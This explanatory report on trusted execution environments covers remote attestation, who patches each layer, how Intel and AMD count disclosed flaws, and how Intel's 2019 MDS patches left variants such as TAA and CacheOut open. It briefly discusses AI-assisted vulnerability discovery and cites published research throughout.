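# Can security patches keep trusted execution environments secure? The record of chip flaws, repairs and vendor disclosure

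## What does a trusted execution environment promise, and which parts of it can be patched?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor. Chip makers design it to protect code and data from the machine's operator and operating system, and cloud companies sell it as "confidential computing". Encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but a program has to decrypt data before working on them, and whoever controls the computer can then ordinarily read them from memory. TEEs aim to protect data while the program is using them.

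A clinic might rent a server to analyse patient records but not trust the server's owner. The owner's administrators control the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine among several customers' virtual machines, and a hypervisor can normally read and alter the memory of all of those virtual machines. With a TEE, the records stay encrypted in memory, so an administrator who copies the memory gets unreadable data. The processor decrypts the records only while the clinic's own program works on them, using a key that no other software on the machine can obtain.

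The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, tried to set common terms in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). The paper lists three properties that a TEE should provide: outsiders cannot view the data in use, change the data, or change the code. Outsiders include the operating system, the hypervisor, other programs on the machine and the people who run it.

A threat model is a vendor's statement of which attackers its product should resist. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, sorts possible attackers into other tenants of the same machine, malicious administrators, people with physical access to the server, and the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain. Vendors design their products to resist tenants and administrators. They exclude the manufacturer and physical attackers, though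 the consortium counts simple physical attacks, such as listening on a memory bus, as in scope. Vendors also don't promise that the program will run, since the server's owner can always switch it off.

So the clinic trusts the chip maker instead of the cloud company. In *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX*, Kisand and Randmets (2025) explain that Intel's customers have to assume that the hardware has no back doors and that Intel behaves honestly, although the inside of the chip remains almost opaque. The vendors do not promise perfect security. In the white paper that presented its current technology, AMD (2020) warned that any computer system has vulnerabilities that "cannot be completely prevented or mitigated".

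### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

The two main designs differ in how much software sits inside the protected area. One of these, the enclave, protects part of one application. In the best-known example, Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), the developer splits a program into a small trusted part, which runs in the enclave, and an untrusted remainder. With Intel's development kit, the developer must also declare every call that may cross the boundary, so an auditor has a definite list of ways in. Splitting a program takes work, and many developers avoid it by using frameworks that put the whole application into the enclave. ANSSI notes that this loses the advantage of a small trusted part.

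A confidential virtual machine protects an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP. AMD's design began in 2017 by encrypting only memory, and later encrypted the processor's registers too. SEV-SNP, the third stage, added protection against tampering. It treats the hypervisor as fully untrusted, and Microsoft Azure, Amazon's AWS and Google Cloud all use it, according to *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024). The clinic could move its existing software into such a machine without rewriting it, but would then also have to trust a Linux kernel and everything else it had installed there.

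Arm TrustZone divides a processor into a normal and a secure world, but does not itself let a distant customer verify what code runs there. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) brings confidential virtual machines to Arm processors. Nvidia's confidential GPUs extend the protection from the main processor to the graphics processor, so a confidential virtual machine can run work on it.

### How the clinic checks the server

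The clinic cannot see the server, so the cloud company could have given it an ordinary one without its knowledge. Remote attestation addresses this by having the hardware sign a statement of what code it is running and at which patch level.

Attestation begins as the host loads the clinic's program. The TEE computes a measurement, which is a hash of the initial code and data, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte. The clinic then sends a random number as a challenge. The hardware puts the measurement, the challenge and its own patch levels into a report and signs it with its attestation key. The challenge prevents the host from replaying an old report.

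The component that signs the report depends on the vendor. On AMD machines it is a separate core, the AMD Secure Processor. IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft internet standard, describes a signing key derived from both a secret in the chip and the machine's patch levels. On Intel TDX machines, a "quoting enclave" checks that the report came from the same machine and then signs it, as Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* explains. The quoting enclave is an SGX enclave, so a customer who picks TDX also depends on SGX.

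The clinic, as the relying party, now checks the signature. One certificate authenticates the chip's key, another authenticates that certificate, and the chain ends at the chip maker's root certificate. If these checks pass, the clinic compares the measurement with the value it expects and looks at the patch level. Intel's *Platform TCB* lists the results it may see, including "UpToDate", "OutOfDate", and "SWHardeningNeeded" for a fully patched machine on which the program itself still needs protective changes. The clinic decides how to act on each result, and may accept an outdated machine for a while if refusing it would stop the clinic's work. If it accepts the machine, it sends the key that unlocks the patient records over a channel that the attestation has tied to the program inside the TEE.

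A matching measurement shows the clinic only that the expected file is running. To know what the file does, someone must rebuild it from readable source code and get the same fingerprint. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) tried this for 115 TEE deployments in *They don't care about this* and could reproduce ten, three of them only with non-public information from the developers. For confidential virtual machines in the cloud, the provider often also supplies the firmware that starts the machine, and ANSSI found no cloud offering that let a customer audit the whole chain from that firmware to the application.

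This procedure depends on the attestation key staying secret. An attacker who extracts the key from one genuine chip can run the clinic's program on an ordinary, unprotected computer, write a report containing the measurement the clinic expects, and sign it. The signature is valid and the certificates lead back to the vendor, because the key is real. The clinic then sends the key that decrypts its records, and the attacker can read them from ordinary memory. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on SGX, Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues describe an emulator they built that does the essential part of this attack. It runs commercial enclaves outside SGX and passes remote attestation with extracted keys. Unless the clinic accepts only particular chips, the attacker can use a key from any machine the clinic would accept, not just the server it rented. A vendor can revoke a leaked key, but only after it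 learns of the leak.

### The layers, and who can change them

The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. A TEE excludes the cloud company's software from the TCB, which still includes parts ranging from the clinic's own program to the chip's wiring. These parts differ in who can repair them and how much disruption the repair causes.

| Layer | Who ships a fix | What has to restart |
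|---|---|---|
| Application code, including the operating system inside a confidential virtual machine | The developer or customer | Usually the enclave or virtual machine; the server keeps running |
| Vendor-signed modules: Intel's quoting enclave, TDX module and authenticated code modules | Intel; the host can load enclaves and the TDX module, while the BIOS carries the code modules | The enclave alone; nothing or a warm restart for the TDX module; a cold restart for code modules |
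| Security-processor firmware: on AMD, its boot loader, its operating system and the SEV-SNP firmware | AMD, normally through the server maker's BIOS package | Normally the server |
| Microcode | Intel or AMD, through the BIOS or the operating system | The server, except for some fixes that take effect while it runs |
| Boot ROM, fused keys and circuit design | Nobody | No restart helps; the owner has to replace the chip |

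The BIOS is the firmware that starts a computer. A warm restart reboots the computer without turning off the power, while a cold restart starts it from a powered-off state. The details about Intel come from its *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, a table of TEE repairs that the company keeps updated.

Some flaws are the application developer's responsibility even though the hardware exposes them. The consortium gives a simplified example of a side channel, which leaks secrets through timing, power use or similar traces. A cryptographic routine works through a secret number bit by bit and performs an extra addition for every 1, so an observer who measures the chip's power use can read the bits. The developer can fix this by adding a dummy addition for every 0, without an update from the chip maker.

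Vendor-signed modules are ordinary software in most respects, and their code grows as features are added. Version 1.5 of the TDX module added 34,862 lines of code to version 1.0, according to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), a joint review by Google and Intel. Because the module is software, it is also comparatively easy to replace. A host can swap it while customers' machines run, if its hypervisor supports that. But the replacement is held only in memory, and the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* warns that it does not survive a reboot. Unless someone also updates the BIOS copy, the host must load the new module again after each reboot.

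Microcode is low-level code inside the processor that the vendor can update after sale. Intel implements the SGX instructions partly in this updatable code and partly in fixed logic, so a patch can change how SGX behaves on a chip sold years earlier. These patches take longer to deliver than normal software updates. SGX assumes a malicious operating system, so Intel could not rely only on the operating system's usual updates. Van Schaik and colleagues describe how it worked through motherboard makers, who had to vet a BIOS update for each product. Some fixes now take a shorter route, in which the operating system loads the new microcode, the host shuts down every enclave, the chip raises the version it reports, and the enclaves start again. Other microcode fixes show up in attestation only after a BIOS update and a restart.

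Outsiders also struggle to judge what a microcode patch does. When Google (2023) reviewed TDX before its release, Intel published the source code of the components under review but left out low-level code such as microcode. Three years later, Swidowski and colleagues still could not obtain the source code of MCHECK, an undocumented routine that runs during a microcode update and checks the platform's configuration.

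Intel's table covers 24 security advisories handled between February 2024 and February 2026. Sixteen of them affect the main fourth-generation Xeon server processors. Of these, eight needed a new TDX module, two needed microcode that the operating system can load, four needed microcode delivered in the BIOS, and two needed a new authenticated code module, also delivered in the BIOS. On a host with the right software, the ten repairs delivered outside the BIOS could be installed without a restart, while the six BIOS repairs required one. Three of the 24 advisories concern MCHECK, the routine that Google's reviewers could not read.

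An advisory can cover several CVEs. A CVE is a public identifier for one disclosed vulnerability, and researchers, vendors and customers use it to make sure they mean the same flaw. Not every flaw gets a CVE; the problems that Google found in TDX before release received none, because Intel was to fix them before the product shipped.

Intel states that nobody can change a processor's circuitry or its cryptographic key fuses after manufacture. Microcode or software can sometimes work around a fault in these fixed parts. But every update to the layers above depends on them, because they check that new firmware comes from the vendor, and a fault in that check puts the updates themselves in doubt. After a product's end-of-servicing date, Intel stops assessing it for vulnerabilities and issuing updates, and Intel's attestation service no longer gives the machine a passing result.

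TCB recovery means patching TCB components and changing keys or certificates so that relying parties can tell patched machines from unpatched ones. Intel tries to do this twice a year.

To protect the clinic, a patch has to remove the flaw and be installed on the rented server, and the clinic has to be able to verify remotely that it was installed. Ordinary software rarely needs this verification, because a computer's owner generally wants it patched. Here the cloud company installs the updates, and it is the company the clinic bought protection against. A dishonest operator could deliberately leave an old flaw unpatched and use it to read the records.

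## How many vulnerabilities do chip vendors disclose each year, and what do the counts show?

Every newly disclosed flaw gives a dishonest operator another chance to leave a server unpatched. It is hard to tell how often such chances arise from the vendors' yearly totals, because they cover everything a company sells, from server processors to Wi-Fi drivers. Intel has published a total for each year from 2019 to 2024.

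| Year | All CVEs | Software | Firmware | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 236 | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 231 | – | – | – |
| 2021 | 226 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 243 | 83 | 141 | 19 |
| 2023 | 353 | 256 | 87 | 10 |
| 2024 | 374 | 272 | 81 | 21 |

The totals up to 2022 come from Intel's *Product Security Report 2022*. The 2022 breakdown and the 2023 figures come from Intel's *2023 Product Security Report* (2024), and the 2024 figures come from *Intel Patched 374 Vulnerabilities in 2024* (Arghire, 2025). Intel's *Platform Security Report* (2026) gives no such total for 2025 and instead compares two kinds of firmware with AMD's.

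Between 2022 and 2024 the total grew by 54%, almost entirely because software flaws more than tripled. Firmware and hardware flaws together fell from 160 to 102. Most of the affected software has little to do with protecting a rented server. Of the 272 software flaws in 2024, 146 were in utilities (Intel's example is a program that updates firmware) and 68 were in drivers. The firmware figure also includes 19 flaws in the start-up code of Intel's mini-PCs.

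Few of these flaws affect TEEs. In 2023, Intel put 14 of its 353 CVEs (4%) in the category of confidential-computing firmware. For 2024, the best guide is Intel's table of TCB recoveries, which lists 12 CVEs, or 3% of that year's total. Both shares are rough because the 2023 category leaves out software such as the SGX development kit, and the 2024 table covers only flaws that require a recovery.

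### Why a count can rise

Intel attributes the jump in software flaws in 2023 to its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws. Intel counted 265 outside researchers in the programme that year, up from 181 in 2022. For one event, it invited 88 hackers to search a single online product, and they found 75 distinct vulnerabilities in 16 days. Those flaws were already in the product, so a year with a high count can leave customers safer than a year with a low one.

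Intel also counts bug bounty reports as a result of its own "proactive" work, so it claims credit for 93% of the flaws it addressed in 2022, although its staff found 56%.

Intel's count of hardware flaws rose from 10 in 2023 to 21 in 2024, which the company again attributes to more searching. In Intel's *Proactive Security Assurance*, Anders Fogh, the technical lead for Intel's offensive security research, says that when engineers find a flaw in a processor still under development, they check whether older chips have it too. These checks produced a significant part of the year's hardware CVEs. Intel also uses formal methods, which prove mathematically that a design obeys stated security rules. Fogh is explaining his own employer's figures, but his account fits the fact that Intel's staff found all 21 flaws. The count was 19 in 2022, so the 2024 rise mostly reversed the previous year's fall.

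The totals normally leave out flaws found before a product's release, because these flaws don't usually get a CVE. Examples include the problems that Google found in TDX and those found by outside firms that Intel hires to examine its products. These firms found an average of 57 vulnerabilities per assessment in 2019 and eight in 2022.

A vendor's count also depends on whether it publishes the vulnerabilities its own staff find. A company that doesn't disclose them will look better than one that does, even if their products are equally flawed. This matters a great deal for the figures Intel uses against AMD.

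### Intel's comparison with AMD

Intel's *2021 Product Security Report* compared processor and graphics flaws at Intel and AMD. Intel could not identify any AMD CVE from that year that AMD credited to its own researchers, so it was comparing flaws that outsiders found in AMD products with all flaws found in Intel products. The two counts also overlapped, because Intel had sold some processors with AMD graphics, and 22 flaws in those graphics parts appeared in both companies' advisories.

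AMD has since begun to publish flaws that its own staff find, which made its figures look worse. In 2023, the first full year of this practice, AMD disclosed 35 flaws in confidential-computing firmware and Intel disclosed 14. AMD's staff had found 24 of the 35, and without those its count would have been 11, lower than Intel's.

Intel's latest comparison covers 2023 to 2025. Its second category is root-of-trust firmware, which runs on the security processor that checks the first code a computer loads at startup. All later checks depend on that first check.

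| Flaws disclosed, 2023–2025 | AMD: own staff | AMD: outsiders | AMD: total | Intel: own staff | Intel: outsiders | Intel: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential-computing firmware | 36 | 19 | 55 | 26 | 5 | 31 |
| Root-of-trust firmware | 72 | 13 | 85 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Intel uses these figures to advertise that AMD had 77% more flaws than Intel in confidential computing and seven times as many in the root of trust. Intel competes directly with AMD and chose the categories.

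The root-of-trust comparison is the weaker of the two because the security processors do different jobs. Intel acknowledges that it built its processor mainly to authenticate firmware during start-up, while AMD's also handles cryptographic functions and random-number generation. AMD's processor also signs attestation reports. A component with more jobs will usually have more code and more flaws, but a higher flaw count in that component doesn't show that the whole platform is less secure.

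Intel also reads too much into the same figure. It describes AMD's security processor as the component responsible for memory encryption, assigns all 85 flaws to it and none to the equivalent Intel component, and concludes that AMD had "100% more vulnerabilities". An increase from zero can't be expressed as a percentage, and the 85 flaws are spread across all the processor's functions, not just encryption.

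For confidential computing, most of the gap between AMD and Intel comes from 2023. Subtracting that year's figures from the three-year totals leaves 20 flaws for AMD and 17 for Intel in 2024 and 2025 combined. AMD's higher 2023 count may be due to a backlog it was working through when it started to publish flaws it had found internally, though Intel's figures cannot confirm this.

Intel may have disclosed at least as many confidential-computing flaws as AMD in 2025. For 2024 alone, Intel claimed that AMD had reported 1.8 times as many as Intel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel roasts AMD and Nvidia in its latest product security report* (2025). No whole numbers fit both that ratio and the remaining totals unless Intel at least matched AMD in 2025. This assumes that Intel sorted flaws in the same way each year, which it may not have done, since it has revised other figures between reports,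 such as the number of researchers in its bounty programme.

Flaws found by outside researchers are somewhat fairer to compare, because a vendor cannot easily suppress them. AMD does worse by this measure, with 19 flaws in confidential-computing firmware to Intel's five. But these counts depend on where researchers choose to look, and a product studied by several university groups will collect more reports than one studied by none.

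### Checking the figures against AMD's bulletins

An outsider cannot reproduce Intel's figure of 55 from the material Intel provides. For 2023, Intel listed the 18 AMD bulletins it used, but not the category it assigned to each CVE. For the three-year comparison, it refers only to public data on the two companies' websites.

AMD's own recent bulletins are more useful because they list which flaws affect each generation of its TEE. In the February 2026 bulletin, AMD (2026) disclosed 20 CVEs in its server processors. It fixed eleven in the SEV firmware, and all eleven affected SEV-SNP, the current generation. AMD's staff found all of them. The May 2026 bulletin (AMD, 2026) added six CVEs. Two affected SEV-SNP, and researchers at ETH Zurich reported both.

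So one bulletin contained more than half as many SEV flaws as Intel's figures imply for AMD in 2024 and 2025 combined. AMD had sent server makers repairs for all eleven flaws during 2025. If Intel had counted flaws by repair date instead of publication date, its comparison would have included these eleven and the result would have changed. The counts are so small that a single bulletin can change which vendor looks worse in a given year.

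Comparable figures for other vendors are scarce. Intel also counted 18 flaws in Nvidia's graphics processors in 2024, all of high severity, and 10 in its own. Those figures cover graphics processors in general, not their confidential-computing mode specifically. They may also reflect how openly each company discloses flaws, since Nvidia may not be publishing its minor ones if all its published flaws are severe.

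Intel compares itself with Arm using a ranking of security practices by the analyst firm ABI Research, which gave Intel 82.2 points, AMD 65, Nvidia 61.7 and Arm 45.3. Intel commissioned the study, which rates companies' practices rather than the number of flaws in their products. Intel has anticipated the objection that comparing vulnerability counts is not an accurate way to assess overall security.

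### Counting recoveries instead

TCB recoveries are a better guide for someone who rents a TEE, because a flaw in a Wi-Fi driver does not trigger one. Intel's table shows five recoveries between February 2024 and February 2026. The last two columns give the number of advisories that affect Intel's third-generation Xeon servers, which offer SGX, and its main fourth-generation Xeon servers, which also support TDX.

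| Recovery | Disclosed | Advisories | CVEs | Third-generation Xeon | Fourth-generation Xeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | February 2024 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 18 | September and November 2024 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 19 | May 2025 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | August 2025 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 21 | February 2026 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

Recoveries came six months apart on average, with gaps ranging from three months to about eight. Customers on fourth-generation servers had to deal with four of the five recoveries, and customers on third-generation servers with two. The newer chip had 16 advisories, four times as many as the older one. Half of the 16 were repairs to the TDX module, which the third generation does not use, so much of the difference comes from the newer technology. Intel and its partners have also searched TDX intensively for flaws, and the table cannot separate the effect of that search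 from that of the extra code.

The table also suggests that Intel's comparison with AMD counts only a narrow category of flaws. The recoveries of 2024 and 2025 cover 26 CVEs, but the comparison allows for at most 17 Intel flaws in those two years. A likely reason is that the table includes flaws in the processor itself, which Intel repairs in microcode and may not count as flaws in confidential-computing firmware. The distinction doesn't matter to the clinic, which has to care about any flaw that requires Intel to renew trust in the TEE.

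The frequency of recoveries partly reflects Intel's calendar, because the company bundles repairs to fit its twice-yearly target. The number of CVEs in each bundle is a better measure of the rate of discovery. The bundles contained 12 CVEs in 2024 and 14 in 2025, too small a change to establish a trend.

AMD does not publish an equivalent list, but its bulletins contain enough information to make a rough one. Each TCB component has a security version number, a counter that rises when the vendor issues a security fix. For the AMD servers codenamed Genoa, the February bulletin lists three releases of SEV firmware between March and June 2025, each with a higher security version number than the last. The May bulletin adds a repair from December 2025 that requires a newer boot loader. A careful customer would therefore have wanted, at least four times in 2025, to raise the minimum version it accepted,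 although AMD published the flaws behind these changes only in 2026.

### Why the number says little about the danger

A count of vulnerabilities gives each one the same weight, however severe it is. Vendors rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The eleven SEV-SNP flaws in AMD's February bulletin scored between 1.8 and 6.9, which is low or medium. One of the two in May scored 8.5. It could let an administrator run their own code on the AMD Secure Processor, and so break the secrecy and integrity of a customer's virtual machine. A customer would have had more reason to worry about that flaw than about most of the eleven.

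The eleven flaws do not include the most severe one in the February bulletin, which is rated 8.7 and could allow a privileged attacker to switch on a debugging interface inside the chip. AMD's table of SEV flaws omits it because the table lists only flaws repaired in the SEV firmware. But AMD says that on two older generations, which lack SEV-SNP, the flaw gives an attacker nothing beyond the access needed to exploit it. This implies that the flaw does matter to SEV-SNP on newer chips.

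CVSS scores can also mislead, and they tend to be too low for TEE flaws because the system reduces a score if the attacker must already have administrator privileges. This makes sense for an ordinary server but not for a TEE, which is meant to keep administrators out. All thirteen SEV-SNP flaws in the two bulletins require high privileges, so each score was reduced for a condition that the clinic has to assume its cloud company meets.

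StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors, is an extreme case. A malicious host can use it to make a confidential virtual machine execute the wrong part of its own code. Its severity score is 3.2, in the lowest band, but Intel, which has an interest in making a rival's flaw sound serious, says it could give an attacker full control over the virtual machine. A customer who patched in order of score, highest first, would have reached this flaw near the end.

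### The 2026 batches and AI-assisted searching

Kovacs (2026) reported in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that Intel and AMD published more than 50 advisories in November 2026, covering over 200 vulnerabilities. Intel alone had a total of 374 in all of 2024. The November vulnerabilities included critical flaws in Intel's TDX software and numerous AMD graphics bugs, and some fixes were still pending or unavailable. If the TDX flaws are in the module that runs on customers' servers, they will require another recovery.

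AI-assisted searching is an obvious possible cause of the increase, since software vendors have seen a much steeper one. *The November 2026 Security Update Review* (Childs, 2026) reports about 1,400 new CVEs from Microsoft in October and about 1,090 in November. Microsoft published more than six times as many CVEs in those two months as Intel did in all of 2024. These totals are weak evidence about processors, though, because they count software flaws and do not show how anyone found them.

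The evidence that AI has helped find flaws in TEE firmware is more direct for TDX, though it includes no numbers. In Intel's 2026 report, Andrés Lagar-Cavilla, an engineer at Google Cloud, credits AI tools such as Gemini with helping to identify vulnerabilities during the two companies' joint review of TDX. He singles out two features, live migration (which moves a running virtual machine to another server) and partitioning (which allows virtual machines inside a protected one). It is unknown how many of the flaws people would have missed without AI.

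AI-assisted searching will probably affect the counts differently at each layer. Childs argues that AI is better at working out a flaw from its patch than at finding and exploiting bugs in closed-source software. If Childs is right, AI should raise the number of known flaws in the TDX module, whose source code Intel publishes, sooner than in the closed microcode. A widening gap between the two counts would then partly reflect the availability of source code.

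His argument also implies that once a vendor releases a repair, an attacker can compare the old version with the new one and use AI to work out what was wrong. On a rented TEE, that attacker may be the operator who is supposed to install the repair.

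## How often has a patch left the flaw, or a close variant of it, open?

A server's operator can install every update and still leave the clinic exposed, because some updates don't fully close the flaw. Nobody appears to have published a failure rate for TEE patches. Intel's recovery table lists repairs but doesn't link a new one to the earlier one it corrects. Van Schaik and colleagues' survey of SGX attacks groups them by what they leak and which chips they affect, not by whether the patches worked.

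The survey compares nine classes of attack published between 2018 and 2022. By a rough count, three of them, or a third, read data from buffers that Intel had already patched against leaks in 2019. Intel's table, which starts in 2024, lists 24 advisories, and about four of them, or a sixth, cover repairs to a defence that Intel had already built against the same kind of attack.

These fractions count flaws, not patches, and the samples are skewed. Researchers like to return to a defence that has broken once, and a patch that holds rarely leads to a paper, so published work probably overstates how often patches fail. But some failures may go unreported, because vendors can quietly strengthen a weak patch, and criminals and intelligence agencies don't publish what they find. The counts also leave out patches that worked until an operator loaded older firmware over them.

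### What the 2019 patch cleared

Processors save time by starting on instructions before checking whether the program needs the result or is allowed to have it. If not, they discard the result, but the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory beside each core. An attacker can read those traces by timing later memory accesses. In 2018 an attack called Foreshadow used this effect to read the contents of SGX enclaves.

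In May 2019, Intel and several research teams disclosed a group of related flaws called microarchitectural data sampling (MDS). These flaws leak data from small buffers inside the core, which hold it as it moves between parts of the chip. The most important buffer here is the line fill buffer, which sits between the cache and slower memory. When certain memory reads go wrong, the processor briefly supplies whatever is in this buffer, even if it belongs to another program. *MDS*, by VUSec, a security group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam that found many of the flaws, describes leaks from other programs, other virtual machines and SGX enclaves.

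Intel could not stop its existing chips from leaking the buffers' contents, so it tried to remove sensitive data from the buffers before it could leak. A microcode update made an existing instruction overwrite them. Intel's *Microarchitectural Data Sampling* explains that software had to clear the buffers whenever the processor switched to a program that the previous one did not trust. For enclaves, the processor cleared them on exit.

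Clearing the buffers when a core switches from the victim to the attacker does not help if both run at the same time. Hyper-threading lets an Intel core run two programs at once, and both use the same buffers. An SGX machine therefore had to have hyper-threading turned off before it could attest as fully trusted.

### What the patch missed

On some chips, the clearing itself was faulty. Van Schaik, Milburn and colleagues (2019) found in *Addendum 1 to RIDL* (RIDL is VUSec's name for its version of the attack) that the new microcode overwrote the buffers with stale data, which could also be sensitive. Intel replied that only its Skylake chips for personal computers had this bug. The researchers' example was a Kaby Lake chip, from the next generation, which Intel may count as part of the Skylake family. A fix that used ordinary software instead of microcode seemed to clear the buffers properly,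 but it was much slower.

The patch also missed a second way to trigger the leak. Intel's Transactional Synchronization Extensions (TSX) let a program group several memory operations so that they take effect together or not at all. If the processor abandons such a group, reads still in progress can pick up old data from the buffers. This variant, TSX Asynchronous Abort (TAA), worked even on newer chips that Intel had described as immune to MDS. VUSec's first demonstration took 24 hours to steal the hash of an administrator's password, but a student using TAA did it in about 30 seconds.

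It seems fair to count TAA as a variant that the May patch should have covered, though this depends partly on how it is classified. Intel (2019) gave it a separate CVE because it used a new mechanism, but acknowledged that it affected the same buffers. Intel's *Guidance for System Administrators to Mitigate Transient Execution Side Channel Issues* calls TAA a subset of the MDS technique. VUSec had also sent Intel working examples of TAA in September 2018, almost eight months before the patch. Intel paid a bounty for that submission but told VUSec in July 2019 that it had overlooked the examples.

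Intel released a second round of fixes in November 2019. Red Hat's *Intel November 2019 Microcode Update* lists an entry for incomplete fixes to the earlier MDS protections. The new microcode allowed operating systems to turn TSX off on chips made after late 2018. The second round also fell short. VUSec had tested the latest microcode in October and still found leaks.

Turning TSX off had another weakness for enclaves, because the operating system could turn it back on. That is acceptable on an ordinary computer, but SGX is meant to protect enclaves even from a malicious operating system.

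### CacheOut

The next variant became public in January 2020. *CacheOut* (van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker could get a victim's data into the fill buffer after the patch had cleared it. The patch left the victim's data in the cache, and the attacker could force the processor to push them out to make room for other data. The displaced data sometimes passed through the fill buffer. Intel had not documented this path, and the researchers discovered it by experiment.

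Earlier researchers had noticed that data still leaked after the patch, at about 0.1 bytes a second. CacheOut reached about 2.85 kibibytes a second, nearly 30,000 times as fast. It also let the attacker choose which data to steal, whereas the original attacks could only take whatever passed through the buffers. It worked on fully updated Whiskey Lake chips, which Intel had designed to resist MDS.

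CacheOut was especially serious for SGX because it let an attacker read an enclave's data while the enclave was not running. Code written to resist side channels could not protect that data.

In *SGAxe*, van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues then used CacheOut against Intel's own quoting enclave and extracted the attestation key from a machine with every available countermeasure switched on. An attacker with this key could have deceived the clinic even if it had accepted only fully patched machines.

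Intel had early warning of this leak. A draft of VUSec's original paper warned that the whole cache needed clearing too, but the group removed the sentence before publication in May 2019 because Intel had not yet fixed the problem. *ZombieLoad Attack*, which had found MDS independently, reported the cache leak to Intel that month. Intel released microcode to address it in June 2020, more than four months after the leak became public.

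Outside SGX, the flaw did not affect cloud servers that had received the patch for Foreshadow, according to Wired's *Intel Is Patching the Patch for the Patch for Its ‘Zombieload’ Flaw* (2020). Intel explains that when a cloud company fully applies that patch, sensitive data belonging to the hypervisor and other customers is no longer in the cache when a malicious virtual machine runs. The older patch therefore protected ordinary virtual machines against the newer attack, but not enclaves.

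CacheOut may also not have been a new flaw. Daniel Gruss, one of the ZombieLoad researchers, told PortSwigger for *Err, isn’t this just ZombieLoad?* that his team did not even call CacheOut a new variant. If Gruss is right, the SGX survey should list eight classes instead of nine, but the case that the 2019 patch failed is stronger.

### CrossTalk and stale device data

Earlier patches dealt with leaks inside one core. In June 2020, VUSec's *CROSSTalk* described a "staging buffer" that all the cores share. Some instructions fetch data from outside their own core, and the results stay in this buffer until overwritten. An attacker on another core can pull the leftover data into that core's fill buffer and read it there with the older technique. VUSec recovered an enclave's whole private signing key after the enclave produced a single signature.

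Intel's repair locks the chip's access to memory while an instruction uses the staging buffer, and clears the buffer before unlocking it. This slows the entire system, so Intel applied it to only three instructions: two that produce random numbers and one that gives an enclave its keys. Data from other instructions could still leak between cores. Intel's *Special Register Buffer Data Sampling* explains that, by the company's own evaluation, only these three had results that might need to stay secret. This is a reasonable compromise for an enclave, which depends heavily on its keys and random numbers, but it relies on Intel's list being complete.

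In June 2022 Intel disclosed another source of leftover data besides the staging buffer, in flaws affecting how its processors read the memory of attached devices. Brinkmann (2022), in *Intel Firmware updates for Memory Mapped I/O security vulnerabilities*, lists four CVEs, the first of which Intel attributes to "incomplete cleanup" of buffers that several cores share. The Linux kernel documentation's *Processor MMIO Stale Data Vulnerabilities* explains that these flaws do not themselves depend on the processor working ahead, but they can move old data into the fill buffers, where an attacker can read it with one of the earlier techniques.

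Intel mostly repeated its 2019 remedy of clearing the fill buffers. In three years it had dealt with data arriving there from the cache, from a buffer shared between cores, and from buffers that serve devices. After these repairs, a faulty read on older chips could still return whatever the fill buffer held.

### The researchers' complaint and Intel's answer

VUSec criticised Intel's "piecemeal" approach of fixing each example that researchers sent in instead of finding the common cause, and later compared it to whac-a-mole. VUSec's page lists four CVEs for flaws that Intel disclosed in May 2019, and six more for related flaws disclosed over the next 13 months. One of the six, a leak from the registers that processors use for bulk arithmetic, required changing only one line of an example that Intel already had.

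The researchers also thought that Intel had misled the public. Cristiano Giuffrida of Vrije Universiteit told the New York Times that Intel's message in May was "everything is fixed", which his group, VUSec, knew was inaccurate (Zetter 2019). Daniel Genkin of the University of Michigan complained to Wired about "symptomatic fixes". These researchers stood to gain professionally if their findings were seen as important, although Intel was also paying for part of VUSec's work.

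Intel accepted part of the criticism, acknowledging that neither the May nor the November patch fixed everything the researchers had submitted, according to 9to5Mac. Engadget's *Intel fixes CPU security flaw it said was patched in May (updated)* (2019) quotes Intel as saying the November fixes would "substantively reduce" the possibility of an attack. Intel also promised more microcode. In January 2020 it argued that its patches had "cumulatively and substantially reduced the overall attack surface", according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Responds to ZombieLoad and CacheOut Attacks* (2020).

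Both sides can be right. A partial fix helps an ordinary computer, where an attacker may give up if the easy routes are closed. It helps an enclave much less, because an attacker who operates the machine has full control of it and unlimited time, and needs only one route to the attestation key. Genkin's objection is harder to assess. Intel may have been unable to stop old chips from leaking through microcode updates, in which case treating the symptom was the only option short of replacing the chips. That would not excuse Intel for missing variants that researchers had already sent it.

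### Which chips escaped which attacks

Redesigned chips offer a better test of whether a vendor can remove a flaw for good. Van Schaik and colleagues checked their nine attack classes against eight generations of Intel processors. Besides the attacks already described, the classes include these:

- In the graphics leak, the chip's built-in graphics processor can read part of an enclave's memory.
- Plundervolt and V0LTpwn, which the survey counts as one class, use software to lower the chip's voltage until it makes calculation errors that reveal keys.
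- PLATYPUS infers secrets from the chip's own reports of its power use.
- ÆPIC Leak reads unused parts of a chip's interrupt controller and gets old data back, including enclave data.

| Generation | Attack classes that affect it | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Skylake (2015), Kaby Lake (2016), Coffee Lake (2017) | 8 of 9 | All except ÆPIC Leak |
| Coffee Lake Refresh (2018), Whiskey Lake (2019) | 7 | All except Foreshadow and ÆPIC Leak |
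| Comet Lake (2020) | 4 | CrossTalk, stale device data, voltage attacks, PLATYPUS |
| Ice Lake (2021) | 4 | Stale device data, ÆPIC Leak, voltage attacks, PLATYPUS |
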